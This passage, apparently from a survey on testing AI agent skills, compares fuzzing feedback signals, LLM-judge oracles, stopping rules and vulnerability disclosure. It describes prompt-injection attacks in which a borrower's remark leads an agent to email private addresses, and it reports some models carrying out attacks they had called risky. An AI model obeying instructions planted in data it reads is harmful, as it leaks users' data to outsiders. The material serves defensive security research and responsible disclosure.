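| No rewriting, only the first requests | 25 |
| Standard attack prompts in place of model-written first requests | 19 |

Choosing requests by distance found only one more vulnerability than choosing them at random. Adding the model's rating found seven more. The researchers did not test the rating without distance, so distance may still help when combined with the rating. They also report no repeated runs, so the difference of one could easily be luck.

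The first requests found most of the vulnerabilities (25) without any search, because a model told which functions led to a dangerous call could often write a request that reached it. This information helped mainly with writing those first requests, and much less with measuring how close a failed request had come to the call.

### Four signals compared

Alongside code distance and tool sequences, SEFZ's labelled trace and SkillAttack's written diagnosis of each failure are the other main signals for guiding tests of agents. Each has lost at least one of the properties that make coverage useful:

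| Signal | Cost beyond running the agent | Repeatability | What it can detect | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code distance (AgentFuzz) | One analysis of the code, then light recording | Exact for a given run, but the agent may take another path next time | How close a run came to a known dangerous call | Scores zero when the code map has a gap, and cannot measure flaws in prose |
| Tool sequence (VeriGrey) | One log entry per tool call | Exact for a given run, but the next run may differ | New tools and new orders of use | Treats harmless variation as progress, and misses harm that needs no new tool call |
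| Labelled trace (SEFZ) | Two extra runs per request, plus model calls to help label events | Exact once the labels are in place, but the labels may vary | Whether a step used sensitive data, changed something or asked for confirmation | A wrong label can hide progress or invent it |
| Written diagnosis (SkillAttack) | A model call to read the whole run | Two readings of the same run may differ | In principle anything in the record, including why the agent refused | The model can give a wrong explanation, and the next prompt will then address the wrong problem |

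All of these signals are slower to collect than coverage, because every reading requires an agent run. If a run took one minute, the 4,096 tries in the four-byte example would take nearly three days. A search limited to 50 or 100 runs needs more information from each one, which is a good reason to use a model's written diagnosis despite its unreliability. A diagnosis can include the reason for a refusal, such as a suspicious-looking request, whereas a tool sequence shows only that the agent stopped.

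The feedback signal's level of detail matters too. In Böhme and colleagues' study, libxml2, a library for reading XML files, had about 102,000 branches, so a fuzzer could keep finding new ones for a long time. SEFZ measures novelty by combinations of four event types, three link types and five basic labels. This gives only 60 combinations, although finer labels would allow more. Once a search has produced them all, no later result can count as new.

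VeriGrey may have the opposite problem. It logs each tool's name and the details the agent passed to it, such as a file name. If VeriGrey compares both, saving a draft under a slightly different file name creates a new sequence, and nearly every run will look like progress. Comparing only the names would avoid this, but then reading the wording guide and reading the private notes would look identical. The paper describes the name and details together as the label for a call, but doesn't explain how VeriGrey handles trivial differences.

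A tester could reduce this problem by grouping similar details, such as by treating all files in the drafts folder as one. *FLARE* (2026), which tests systems of several cooperating agents, takes a related approach. It maps the meaning of logged messages, reasoning and tool calls to a set of identifiers before measuring coverage. Any grouping depends on an assumption about which differences matter. In the library, a tester could sensibly separate files about borrowers from all others, but a general-purpose fuzzer would have no rule for doing so.

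### Do the ablations support the comparison with fuzzing?

In all three published ablations, the search found fewer flaws or completed fewer attacks when it could not use feedback from earlier runs. VeriGrey's result fell by 11.1 percentage points, and AgentFuzz missed eight of its 34 vulnerabilities when it chose requests at random. SEFZ's smaller ablation also showed a decline, while SkillAttack has no ablation of its feedback. The agreement among three teams is some evidence that feedback helps, although none of them reports repeating the comparison to see how much chance affects it.

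There is only poor evidence that these signals do for agents what coverage does for programs. In the four-byte example, the mutations are random and the whole improvement comes from feedback. In the agent tests, model-written inputs matter more than feedback. SEFZ did worse with fixed paraphrases than without feedback, AgentFuzz did worst when it started from standard attack prompts, and about two-thirds of VeriGrey's advantage over its baseline came from better rewriting. These systems work less like AFL than like a tester who knows the product and uses the log from each failure to write a better input.

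The most useful feedback also often came from a model. AgentFuzz gained far more from a model's rating than from code distance. VeriGrey let its rewriting model read the failed run, and the feedback that SEFZ removed in its ablation may have been a similar record of past attempts. None of the ablations isolates the central rule of coverage-guided fuzzing, which is to keep an input because it produced new behaviour.

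A better experiment would change only the rule for which texts to keep. One version of VeriGrey would keep texts that led to new tool sequences, and another would keep the same number of texts chosen at random. Both would use the same rewriting model, give it the same information about failed runs, and have the same budget of agent runs. If the first version found more successful injections over repeated trials, that would justify comparing new tool sequences to code coverage as a feedback signal.

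## Checking whether a hit is real and what an empty search shows

A feedback signal can be wrong fairly often and still guide a search usefully. The oracle needs to be more reliable because someone will investigate every hit it reports and may trust any skill it clears.

### A crash that anyone can replay

When a fuzzer crashes an image program, the maintainer can open the saved file in the same version of the program and see the same crash or memory error. Nobody has to trust the fuzzer or debate what the program should do, since no image file should crash it.

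Fuzzers that detect only crashes miss bugs that leave the program running. *Investigating Metamorphic Fuzz Oracle Enhancement via Large Language Models* (Qian, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,068 drivers, the small programs OSS-Fuzz uses to feed inputs to a library. Of these, 63.9% relied on crashes alone to detect bugs, and only 18.9% checked whether the library behaved correctly.

Checking for correct behaviour requires a rule for what counts as correct. For example, one driver for a compression library calculates a file's checksum piece by piece, then all at once, and stops with an error if the results differ. Qian and colleagues had language models write 3,475 rules of this kind and found by manual inspection that only 77.3% were applicable, even though it is usually much easier to say what a software library should do than what an agent should do.

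### Four oracles for agent runs

An agent that emails borrowers' addresses to a stranger doesn't crash. Studies of skills have used four other oracles, each with its own errors:

| Oracle | Typical false alarm | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|
| An LLM judge reads the run (SkillAttack) | A harmless run that resembles an attack, or an attempt that could not have worked | A harmful step in the middle of a long record |
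| A program searches a labelled trace (SEFZ) | A permitted action with the same label as a forbidden one | A forbidden action with the wrong label |
| A model compares plans (SkillFuzz) | A useful extra step, or a plan that the agent never carries out | Harm that first appears during the work |
| A program looks for a side effect in a sandbox (SkillSecurer) | An effect that the user allowed, or that would have happened anyway | Harm that the testers did not think to look for |

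SEFZ's verdicts depend on its labels, which Li and colleagues acknowledge can be too coarse or too fine. Posting a comment and registering an address to receive data automatically both count as network actions, so SEFZ could flag a permitted comment as a forbidden registration. If the labels were much finer, a small change in a tool's output could hide a real violation. The evidence about confirmations is firmer because SEFZ records whether the confirmation step ran and succeeded instead of relying on the agent's account.

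A plan shows only what an agent intends to do, so Hu and colleagues also ran their 98 riskiest combinations. But they used the same model, GPT-4o-mini, to identify the unrequested objective in each plan and to decide whether it later appeared in the run. If the model misread a plan, it could misread the run in the same way. Hu and colleagues say the unconfirmed cases mainly involved effects that leave little evidence, such as a change in how an analysis is framed, but some of the predictions may have been wrong.

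A side effect is the closest equivalent to a crash. Mecca and colleagues counted an attack only if it left an effect in the sandbox that they could verify independently. They could be this strict because they had written the hostile text themselves and knew which effect to look for, whereas someone searching for unknown flaws doesn't know this in advance.

*Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) uses programs to check for violations that are visible in a tool's inputs, its results or the state of the system, and an LLM judge for cases that need interpretation. The judge isn't told which skills the agent loaded or which experimental condition it is assessing. Only actions that the agent carried out count as violations, so blocked attempts are excluded.

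### Model judges against human labels

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad et al., 2025) compared the verdicts of 12 LLM judges with expert labels on 1,302 runs by agents using websites. No judge was right more than 69.8% of the time when it reported that an agent had completed its task. The experts also marked runs in which the agent did something unnecessary that could have unintended side effects, which is closer to a security finding. A judge based on GPT-4o mini caught 70.8% of these runs, but only 7.2% of its warnings were correct.

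Hand-written rules made the opposite mistake. They detected only 55.9% of the real successes, although 83.8% of the tasks they marked as successful had succeeded.

Those judges used models from 2024 and early 2025, but agreement with people seems to depend on how clear the question is as well as on the model. In *LPS-Bench* (2026), each case had its own safety criterion. Two people agreed on 210 of 216 runs, and the judge, DeepSeek-R1, matched them on 202 of those. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), annotators judged more generally whether an agent had stayed within its authority and safety limits. They agreed on only 128 of 160 runs, and the judge, GPT-5.4, matched them on 109 of those. GPT-5.4 is much newer than DeepSeek-R1, so the lower agreement probably reflects vaguer criteria or harder cases. A still newer judge, Claude Opus 5.5, matched manual safety labels on 269 of 300 interactions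 in *DailySafe* (2026).

An overall error rate can hide differences between the groups that a study wants to compare. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) tested whether agents become less safe when they can draw on memories of earlier work. A person checked a Claude Sonnet 3.5 judge's verdicts on 855 pairs of replies, one written with memory and one without:

| Replies | Unsafe according to the person | Unsafe according to the judge | Safe replies that the judge called unsafe |
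|---|---|---|---|
| Without memory | 83 (9.7%) | 114 (13.3%) | 35 of 772 (4.5%) |
| With memory | 177 (20.7%) | 287 (33.6%) | 112 of 678 (16.5%) |

Memory raised the share of unsafe replies by about 20 percentage points by the judge's count, but by 11 by the person's count. A comparison of agents with and without a skill could similarly overstate the skill's effect if loading the skill makes harmless runs look more suspicious.

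Judges may also be less reliable on long runs. In *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026) cite an earlier analysis of the *AgentRewardBench* data in which three judges recognised 84% to 88% of successes in the shortest third of runs, but only 18% to 48% in the longest third. They caution that length alone may not explain the drop. In a partly simulated test with four agents, correcting every agent's score with the same two error rates never produced the right ranking in 250 trials. Adding human checks of a random sample of runs almost eliminated the bias. The sample must include runs that the judge cleared, and each checked run must be weighted to account for the unchecked runs it represents.

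Judges can also be better designed. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) have a model write success criteria before it sees the run, then look for evidence on each criterion separately. Another step looks for unrequested side effects. They report false positive rates of 1% to 8%, compared with at least 22% and 45% for two earlier judges. *VeriCUA* (2026) describes a judge that inspects the application itself and can decline to decide. Its false positive rate was about half that of an ordinary model judge on two benchmarks (7.7% against 15.4%, and 13.9% against 27.9%), and it gave a verdict on about 80% of runs. Both studies judged task completion, so their error rates may not apply to security. But undecided verdicts would be useful in security work because they identify runs that people should check themselves.

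### How a search collects the judge's mistakes

A search that revises its prompts until a judge accepts one, as SkillAttack does, tends to select runs that the judge misreads. If the judge treats any run that opens the library's address book as a data leak, and real leaks are harder to produce, most of the reported hits will be false. The judge's error rate on random runs is therefore a poor estimate of its error rate on the hits that a search selects.

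*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) provides evidence of this from chatbots. The researchers collected 6,642 human labels for answers to harmful requests and compared them with the verdicts of four judges. One attack, Best-of-N, tries up to 10,000 slightly altered versions of a request and keeps the answer that a judge rates most harmful. In one comparison, its success rate was the highest of any attack before correction for false alarms and the lowest afterwards. The evidence is weaker for attacks that improve a prompt step by step, because neither human ratings of harm nor the judges' scores clearly rose as those attacks progressed.

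The study found that judges performed little better than chance, but people labelled only answers that another judge had already flagged, which left out the many obvious refusals. The four judges were also older, specialised models that assessed text rather than an agent's actions. The paper's counts put the share of flagged answers that were really harmful at 22%, but the percentage printed beside them is 78%. The paper also reports that labels for more serious harm were rarer, which supports the lower figure.

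Asking a second model to confirm each hit helps less than one might expect, because judges tend to make the same mistakes. On answers that all the other judges had misjudged, the remaining judge was right as little as 17% of the time. Researchers should at least not use the same judge to guide the search and confirm its results. It would be better still to use a program that checks, for example, whether a letter was sent or a record was deleted.

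### Eighteen real hits in 67 reports

Even without a search that favours the judge's mistakes, false alarms can outnumber real hits when flaws are rare. Suppose 2% of 1,000 runs contain a real violation, and a judge catches 90% of violations but wrongly flags 5% of harmless runs:

| | Judge reports a hit | Judge reports nothing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real violation | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Harmless run | 49 | 931 | 980 |
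| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 67 reported hits (27%) are real, even though the judge is right about 949 of the 1,000 runs (94.9%). A judge that never reported a hit would have an accuracy of 98%. High agreement with human labels is therefore weak evidence that a judge's hits are real, unless the study also reports how many of those hits were correct.

For half of the hits to be real, the judge's false alarm rate would have to be about 1.8%. A second check with the same error rates would leave about 16 real hits and two or three false ones, but only if its mistakes were unrelated to the first judge's.

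Human review doesn't settle every case either. Reviewers split on 16 of the 84 SkillSecurer findings that a majority confirmed, and on 13 of the 16 that a majority did not confirm. Reporting only the majority verdict hides how many cases were close.

### Results that change between runs

A saved image file will normally crash the same program every time, while a saved prompt may trigger a flaw in an agent only occasionally. If a flaw appears in 30% of runs, three independent runs will miss it 0.7³, or 34%, of the time. Rarer flaws need many more runs:

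| Share of runs in which the flaw appears | Chance that three runs miss it | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 34% | 9 |
| 10% | 73% | 29 |
| 5% | 86% | 59 |
| 1% | 97% | 299 |

These figures assume that the judge catches every violation. If it catches only 90%, three runs will miss the 30% flaw 39% of the time. A maintainer who tries a reported prompt three times without reproducing the flaw therefore has little reason to dismiss the report. "The agent sent the letter without confirmation in 6 of 20 runs" is much more useful than a claim that the attack works.

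A result can also disappear when the model changes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* excluded commercial models partly because providers often update or retire them without notice. If a new model stops obeying borrowers' remarks, the careless instruction is still in the library skill, and the next model may follow it again. A finder should record the exact model and software versions and keep the full trace of each successful run, since they may be unable to produce another.

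### Merging three runs into one trace

SEFZ runs each request three times and merges the results, which gives it a 66% chance of catching a flaw that appears in only 30% of runs.

However, merging can create false paths. In one run, the library agent might ask for confirmation, open the old records and delete them. In another, it might open the records without asking and only list them. If the merged graph treats the two openings as one event, it contains a path from the request to the deletion that bypasses the confirmation. SEFZ also checks that a confirmation came before the action in the conversation, which should remove some false paths, but events from separate runs have no shared order.

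Researchers could check each run separately and report a violation if any run contains one. This would catch the same 66% without creating false paths, and it would show whether the agent broke the rule once or three times. Merging the runs could still help steer the search, because it collects everything the agent did in response to a request, but researchers should confirm a violation in at least one complete run before reporting it.

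### Estimating what an empty search missed

If a search finds nothing, the skill may have no flaw, or the search may have been too short. In 2018, Marcel Böhme proposed that fuzzing researchers borrow a method from ecology. The fewer species an ecologist has caught only once, the less likely the next catch is to be a new species.

Suppose a tester sends the library agent 300 random requests and records the sequence of tools it uses each time. If six sequences appeared exactly once, the chance that the next request produces a new sequence is about 6/300, or 2%. This is because, if the tester picked one of the 300 runs at random, the chance that its sequence appeared in none of the other 299 would be exactly 6/300. If no flaw has appeared yet, and any flaw would show up as a new sequence, the chance that the next request reveals a flaw is at most about 2%.

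Further flaws soon take much longer to find. If three flaws appear once in 100, 1,000 and 10,000 requests, each of the rarer two takes about ten times as long to find as the one before. At a minute per agent run, the three take nearly two hours, about 17 hours and about a week. Böhme and Brandon Falk found a similar pattern in 2020 when they studied fuzzing on almost 300 programs. Twice as many machines found the same bugs in half the time, but the number of machines needed to find more bugs within a fixed time grew exponentially with the number of additional bugs.

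The 2% estimate assumes that every request is drawn from the same source, whatever the earlier results were. Coverage-guided fuzzing breaks this assumption because it builds on its best inputs, and Böhme and two colleagues showed in 2021 that the simple estimates can greatly understate the remaining risk in that case. Adaptive prompting, in which a model reads each failure before writing the next prompt, breaks it further. For example, SkillAttack's success rate on popular skills more than tripled between the second and third rounds, though nothing in the first two rounds suggested it would.

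Agents can also violate the other assumption. An agent that writes a letter revealing one borrower's debts to another may use exactly the same tools as one that writes a correct letter, so counting new tool sequences would miss the flaw.

### When the searches stopped

None of the three skill searches used such an estimate to decide when to stop:

| Search | When it stops | Why a clean result is limited |
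|---|---|---|
| SkillAttack | After one accepted attack, or five rounds on each of up to five weak points | It was still finding successes in the last round |
| SEFZ | After 50 episodes, 15 in a row without a new violation, or once it has covered every rule | A skill with no violations may receive only 15 episodes |
| SkillFuzz | After 200 rounds per task | In a longer test, its lead over random search in severe cases was still growing towards 1,000 rounds |

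Duan and colleagues report that, across all the skills they tested, 10.8% of successes first came in the fifth and final round. A sixth round would probably have found more. Stopping at the first accepted attack saves money, but it doesn't show whether the attack works reliably or whether the skill has other flaws.

Under SEFZ's rule, the skills that appear cleanest may receive the shortest searches. If none of the 15 requests causes a violation, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that at most 18% of such requests would cause one, and this assumes that the requests are independent and the oracle is perfect. SEFZ's requests are not independent, so even this weak guarantee doesn't strictly apply.

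### What a registry could honestly say

A registry that wants a defensible figure could follow its adaptive search with a separate test, using requests written in advance by someone who hasn't seen any results. For the library skill, it might then publish a statement like this:

> We tested version 1.4 of overdue-notices with 300 prepared requests, using the agent software and model listed below. In these runs, the agent never sent a letter or deleted a record without confirmation.

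With no violations in *n* independent runs, the 95% upper limit on the violation rate is about 3/*n*. The registry could therefore add that fewer than 1% of similar requests would cause either violation, assuming its check misses none. If the check catches only 90% of violations, the limit rises to about 1.1%.

The registry should set the number of runs in advance or use a statistical method designed for repeated checks. In simulations by Ameur and colleagues, standard 95% intervals recalculated after every run contained the true value at every check in only 53.5% of cases. Intervals from a method designed for continuous monitoring did so in 99.5% of cases, but they were wider.

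A low upper limit on the failure rate for ordinary requests also gives little protection against an attacker who can keep trying. If a flaw appears in 0.5% of runs, someone who sends 200 messages has a 63% chance of triggering it at least once. The statement doesn't cover hostile text in the remarks column or the effects of other installed skills, and calling the skill "safe" would imply that it covers both.

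The registry could support its statement by planting known flaws in copies of skills and publishing the share that its search finds. Mecca and colleagues tested their scanner this way on 345 skills with planted instructions. It found all of them when it used Claude Sonnet 5, but with DeepSeek V4 Pro it found 91.7% in one collection and 97.0% in the other. Planted instructions may be easier to spot than an author's mistakes, so the search probably finds a smaller share of latent flaws. The registry would have to repeat the test whenever the skill, the model or the agent software changed.

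## Reporting a flaw: who receives it and what they do with it

Suppose a tester has confirmed that an outsider can exploit the remarks step in version 1.4 of the library skill. In 6 of 20 runs, a test remark led the agent to email another borrower's address to an outside account. For a flaw in the image program, the tester would write to the project that maintains the program. The library skill has an author too, but a registry distributes it, one company's agent software sent the email, and another company's model followed the remark.

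### Who can stop the leak

Each of these parties can do something about the leak, and so can the librarian, but they would protect different people:

| Party | What it can change | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|
| The skill's author | The faulty step | Users who install the new version |
| The registry | The listing, by hiding it or adding a warning | People who have not yet installed the skill |
| The agent's maker | Whether the agent may send email without approval | Everyone who uses that agent, with any skill |
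| The model's maker | How readily the model obeys text it reads | Everyone who uses that model, though no model resists every time |
| The librarian | Which skills and permissions her agent has | Her own library |

Agent makers also expect users to do some of the checking. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, makes users responsible for checking that proposed commands are safe before approving them. This helps only if the agent asks for approval and the librarian can recognise a harmful command.

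The tester can check whether the remarks step causes the leaks by deleting it and repeating the 20 runs. If the agent no longer leaks the address, the step is very probably a cause. If the step made no difference, all six leaks would fall among the runs with the original skill only about 1% of the time. If the agent still leaks the address, the skill's author can do little, and the report should go to the maker of the agent or the model. Testing a different model in the same agent software would help to tell which.

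The CERT Coordination Center's guide to vulnerability disclosure describes two ways one problem can involve many parties. In the first, many products contain the same faulty component and must all wait for its maker to fix it, as would happen with copies of the library skill in several registries. In the second, several makers have each built the same weakness into their own products, and each has to produce a fix. This would be the case if four companies' models all obeyed the remark without any encouragement from the skill. Guidelines from FIRST, an international association of security response teams, cover both situations. They encourage the parties to coordinate the timing of publication, because publishing early exposes the users of anyone still working on a fix.

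### Where the report can go

OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety* tells anyone who finds a vulnerability in the source code of a skill on the ClawHub registry to contact the skill's publisher or the linked source repository, because ClawHub does not maintain or patch third-party skills. ClawHub's report button is reserved for unsafe listings, such as malicious skills, misleading descriptions and undeclared permissions. OpenClaw also limits ClawHub's security advisories to flaws in the registry itself. These instructions are hard to reconcile with OpenClaw's trust page from May, whose stated scope includes skills distributed through ClawHub.

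A tester may have no private way to contact a skill's publisher. A skill uploaded as a folder may have no linked repository, and GitHub accepts private vulnerability reports only if the repository's owner has turned that feature on. A public message describing the flaw would inform attackers at the same time as the publisher. The tester could instead post a public request for a private contact without describing the flaw.

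The other large registry, skills.sh, is more open to reports. Its *Contact* page directs reports about skills, as well as reports about the site, to the disclosure process of Vercel, which runs the registry. The page does not explain what Vercel will do about a careless skill that someone else wrote. According to Vercel's *Automated security audits now available for skills.sh*, the registry hides malicious skills from its search results and leaderboard, and shows a warning to anyone who opens their pages directly. A registry could treat a careless skill the same way while its author prepares a fix, but users might then think the author was malicious.

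The large AI companies run reward programmes for flaws in their own products. Under terms from May 2026, Anthropic accepts reports of flaws in its infrastructure and code if the finder supplies a working demonstration. The programme excludes model behaviour such as jailbreaks, which finders can report to a separate email address. OpenAI (2026) launched a safety programme in March that accepts reports of attacks in which a third party's text hijacks one of its agents, provided the attack works at least half the time.

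The terms can also make it awkward to tell several parties. Anthropic asks finders not to reveal a vulnerability to any third party until it gives written permission, though they may report similar vulnerabilities in other organisations' services. It isn't clear that this exception covers telling a volunteer who wrote a skill, since the volunteer runs no service. An older version of Anthropic's policy was clearer and told finders to send a separate report to each affected organisation. The tester can avoid the problem by telling the author before the company, or by asking the company for permission in the first message.

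In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws or incidents, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and the CERT Coordination Center. Eight coordinated with other organisations after receiving a report, and only three let the reporter stay anonymous. Many of the AI researchers they consulted did not know these channels existed, and even more did not know about the organisations that coordinate reports. A tester who gets no answer from a skill's author can turn to the CERT Coordination Center, which accepts reports about any maker's system.

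### Evidence that depends on the model

The person who receives the report will probably try to reproduce the leak, perhaps with a different model. Mecca and colleagues ran attacks on their five skills with six models, recording one result for each pairing of a skill and a model. The attacks worked in 13 of the 30 pairings:

| Model | Skills on which the attack worked |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 of 5 |
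| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 5 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 1 of 5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3 of 5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 4 of 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 4 of 5 |

An author who checked these reports with Claude Sonnet 5 could have dismissed all five, although four of the skills failed with at least one other model. The fifth skill put text from a request into a command without making it safe first. No model carried out the attack on it, and some rewrote the command safely without being asked. The skill still contained the faulty line, so the report could have used that line as its only evidence.

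A model's stated suspicions offer little protection. On two of the skills, all six models described the hostile text as risky in their transcripts, yet several still carried out the attack. A report should therefore describe what the agent did, cite the trace as evidence, and treat the agent's comments as background.

OpenAI's 50% threshold gives its staff a result they can reproduce, but it is a poor measure of danger because an attacker can send the same message to many people. It is also hard to apply to borderline flaws. A flaw that works exactly half the time has only about a 59% chance of succeeding ten or more times in 20 runs, so whether it qualifies depends largely on luck.

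Makers of models told Longpre and colleagues that they need the model's version, the way the person reached it (such as a website or another company's product) and the location, which matters for local law. Most reporting forms ask only for the model's name or leave the rest to a free-text box. For the library skill, a useful report might read:

> One step in the skill overdue-notices 1.4 tells the agent to follow requests in the remarks column, which borrowers write. Anyone with a library card could use this flaw without access to the agent. In our tests, the agent emailed a test borrower's address to an outside test account in 6 of 20 runs with model A and 0 of 20 with model B. With the step removed, this happened in 0 of 20 runs with either model. The agent had permission to send email without an approval step. We have included the registry link, a copy of the skill's files, the agent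 software and model versions, and traces of all 80 runs. We informed the registry on the same day and have published nothing so far.

The last entry is easy to forget, but organisations that receive reports told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know whether a flaw is already public, or soon will be, to decide how urgent it is. Only two of the 12 systems include a question about this. The report leaves out the wording of the test remark, which the tester can send separately to anyone who needs it to reproduce the result.

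### A number and a score

The CVE definition is broad enough to include a carelessly written skill, but the papers on SEFZ, SkillSecurer and SkillAttack report no CVE identifiers for one. AgentFuzz reports identifiers for many of the flaws it found in agents' code. An agent usually has a project behind it that can publish an advisory, whereas a skill may have only one volunteer who has never requested an identifier. A CVE record for a skill also needs a clear product name and version, which are hard to establish when other registries carry copies under different names.

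Severity scores are a worse fit. Most advisories use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, maintained by FIRST, which runs from 0 to 10. The scorer describes how an attacker reaches the flaw, how complex the attack is, what access and help it requires, and how much damage it does to confidentiality, integrity and availability. In version 3.1, the library leak can have several scores:

| Assumption | Score | Rating |
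|---|---|---|
| The leak exposes all borrowers' addresses, and the attack is simple | 5.7 | Medium |
| The same leak, but success depends on conditions the attacker can't control | 4.8 | Medium |
| A simple attack that also lets a borrower change and delete all the records | 8.0 | High |

All three rows assume that the attacker has a library account and that the librarian has to ask for letters. The scoring system has no entry for a success rate, so a remark that works in one run out of 20 gets the same score as one that works in six out of 20. Version 4.0 lets the scorer record that an attack may need several attempts, but not how many.

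The severity score depends more on the agent's permissions than on how often the attack works, and the skill's author doesn't control those permissions. Software library authors have the same difficulty, and the scoring guidance for libraries is to assume a reasonable worst case. Applied to skills, that guidance would give a high score to almost any skill that follows strangers' instructions, since some user will have connected it to an agent with wide permissions. Users would learn more from a sentence such as "a borrower can make the agent do anything the librarian allows it to do" than from the score, because they can compare the sentence with their own settings.

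*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) assigns stable identifiers to 487 public disclosures about agents and merges reports of the same event. Unlike a CVE number, its entries also show separately whether someone demonstrated a flaw and whether anyone suffered harm. The registry includes only public cases, so readers can't use it to calculate how often agents fail.

### What happened to the reported flaws

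Li and colleagues, who built SEFZ, have published the most detailed account of what happened after a skill study. They reported violations in 26 skills to the skills' maintainers and to OpenClaw. When they submitted the paper, maintainers or the platform had confirmed three. The platform had also temporarily hidden the smart-home skill that unlocks doors without confirmation, which it classed as urgent. The paper does not make clear whether this skill was one of the three, or report how many of the 26 had been fixed.

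Three confirmations out of 26 is low, but the maintainers had little time to respond. The researchers collected the skills on 7 March 2026 and published the paper in May, so even the earliest report was less than 90 days old at publication. Some of the other maintainers may have been working on a fix, while others may have disagreed that breaking a skill's own rule is a vulnerability or never seen the report.

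In the smart-home case, ClawHub also did more than its current instructions call for. It now tells finders to report flaws in third-party skills to the publisher, yet in this case it assessed the flaw and hid the listing. Hiding the listing protected people who might have installed the skill later, but could not remove the skill from computers that already had it. ClawHub's moderation documentation does not mention notifying existing users.

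Mecca and colleagues notified the developers of the five skills they had attacked and offered to help with repairs. They do not report any replies. They withheld the skills' names, but their appendix prints the vulnerable lines, and because the skills are public, a search for those lines might identify the skills. Paraphrasing the lines would have protected the skills' users better. It is unclear whether anyone told the developers of the other skills in which the study's reviewers had confirmed flaws.

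*Scan Before You Install* disclosed ten working attacks to the affected maintainers, covering medium- and high-severity flaws. It tested other attacks on exact copies of the skills, using fake credentials and receivers the researchers controlled. These precautions protect real users during the research, but protecting them afterwards requires a report to the maintainer.

The April 2026 version of Duan and colleagues' paper on SkillAttack does not mention disclosure, though they may have contacted skill authors without writing about it. Their search code is public. Their worked example identifies the service that the job-posting skill uses and the file that contains its key, so a reader could probably find the skill. Reporting the key might well have led to a fix, since skill authors fixed most such keys after Zhang's disclosures. A leaked key is an unusually easy case because the author can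 see the problem without running an agent and knows exactly what to replace.

Researchers can disclose a flaw responsibly and still publish most of what others need to judge their work. They could report how many authors they contacted, when, and how many replied, disagreed or published a fix. Without those figures, we can't tell whether skill authors ignore reports more often than other maintainers do.

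### How long to wait

A deadline puts pressure on the author, but the usual 90 days may be too long now that AI models find flaws quickly. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announced shorter periods for the flaws that the company finds in other people's software. They apply to reports it sends from 1 January 2027:

| Event | Until the end of 2026 | From 2027 |
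|---|---|---|
| Publication of a high-severity or critical flaw without a fix | 90 days | 30 days |
| Publication of any other flaw without a fix | 90 days | 45 days |
| Referral to an outside coordinator if the maintainer does not respond | 30 days | 15 days |
| Full technical details after a fix is available | 45 days | 30 days |
| Deadline when attackers are already using the flaw | 7 days | 7 days |

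Anthropic argues that when one model finds a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too, so the flaw may not stay private for three months. The company says it is seeing more of these rediscoveries but gives no rate. Its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* allows another 14 days if a maintainer is making progress, and says Anthropic will usually accept the maintainer's view of how severe a flaw is.

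The case for a short deadline is fairly strong for skills, because anyone can read and scan a public skill, and the author of the library skill could remove the remarks step in a few minutes. But a volunteer may take a month to read the message. A flaw that requires a change to the agent software or the skill format will also take longer to fix, and Anthropic's policy allows for such cases.

It is hard to know how much publishing a flaw pressures makers to fix it. *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, 2026) reports on flaws that the firm Alt Security found in software using the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that connects AI assistants to other systems. Makers had fixed all five flaws that the firm had identified publicly, but many of the dozens it had reported privately were still unfixed. Publicity may have led to the fixes, but careful finders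 wait for a fix before publishing, which would produce the same pattern even if publicity had no effect.

The finder also has to decide what to publish when the deadline passes. A file that crashes the image program becomes less dangerous as users update, whereas a prompt may remain useful to attackers. Correcting the library skill would protect its users from a stranger's remark, but the same wording might still persuade a model to obey it in an email or on a web page, with another skill or with none.

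The tester could therefore publish the faulty step, the affected versions, the effect and the number of successful runs, and send the exact wording of the remark only to the makers of the agent and the model. The librarian would learn everything she needs to protect herself, but other researchers would find it harder to check the result. A skilled attacker who knows about the faulty step could still write a new remark, so withholding the wording mainly slows down people who would only have copied it.

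If the author never answers, the registry can protect users better than the finder can. It could hide the skill or attach a warning when the deadline passes, without publishing an attack. ClawHub already places holds on listings after some severe findings, but it would need to accept reports about latent flaws and say how long an author has to respond.

### More reports than fixes

Shorter deadlines work only if someone has time to deal with the reports. The clearest recent figures come from Project Glasswing, which Anthropic started in April 2026 to let selected organisations use its Mythos model to find flaws in important software. Anthropic also reports flaws to open-source projects itself and keeps a public ledger of them. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) describes an outside review that counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another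 4,866 reported to maintainers, so about 4% of the reported flaws had a recorded fix.

*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), a review by the security firm VulnCheck, reports that the ledger had grown by nearly 12,000 findings since September but recorded only 15 more fixes. The ledger contained 37,966 findings, including 1,654 duplicates and 419 that had been withdrawn. VulnCheck also found that curl's maintainers had rejected 19 of the 34 published reports from OSS Scanner, the service that sends them findings without human review.

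Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compares these claims with Anthropic's figures and argues that part of the criticism misreads those figures. The ledger omits flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find in their own products and quietly repair. Dividing the 217 fixes by all 37,966 findings would also be misleading, because maintainers had never received most of those findings. In October, Anthropic named its limited capacity for human review as the main bottleneck.

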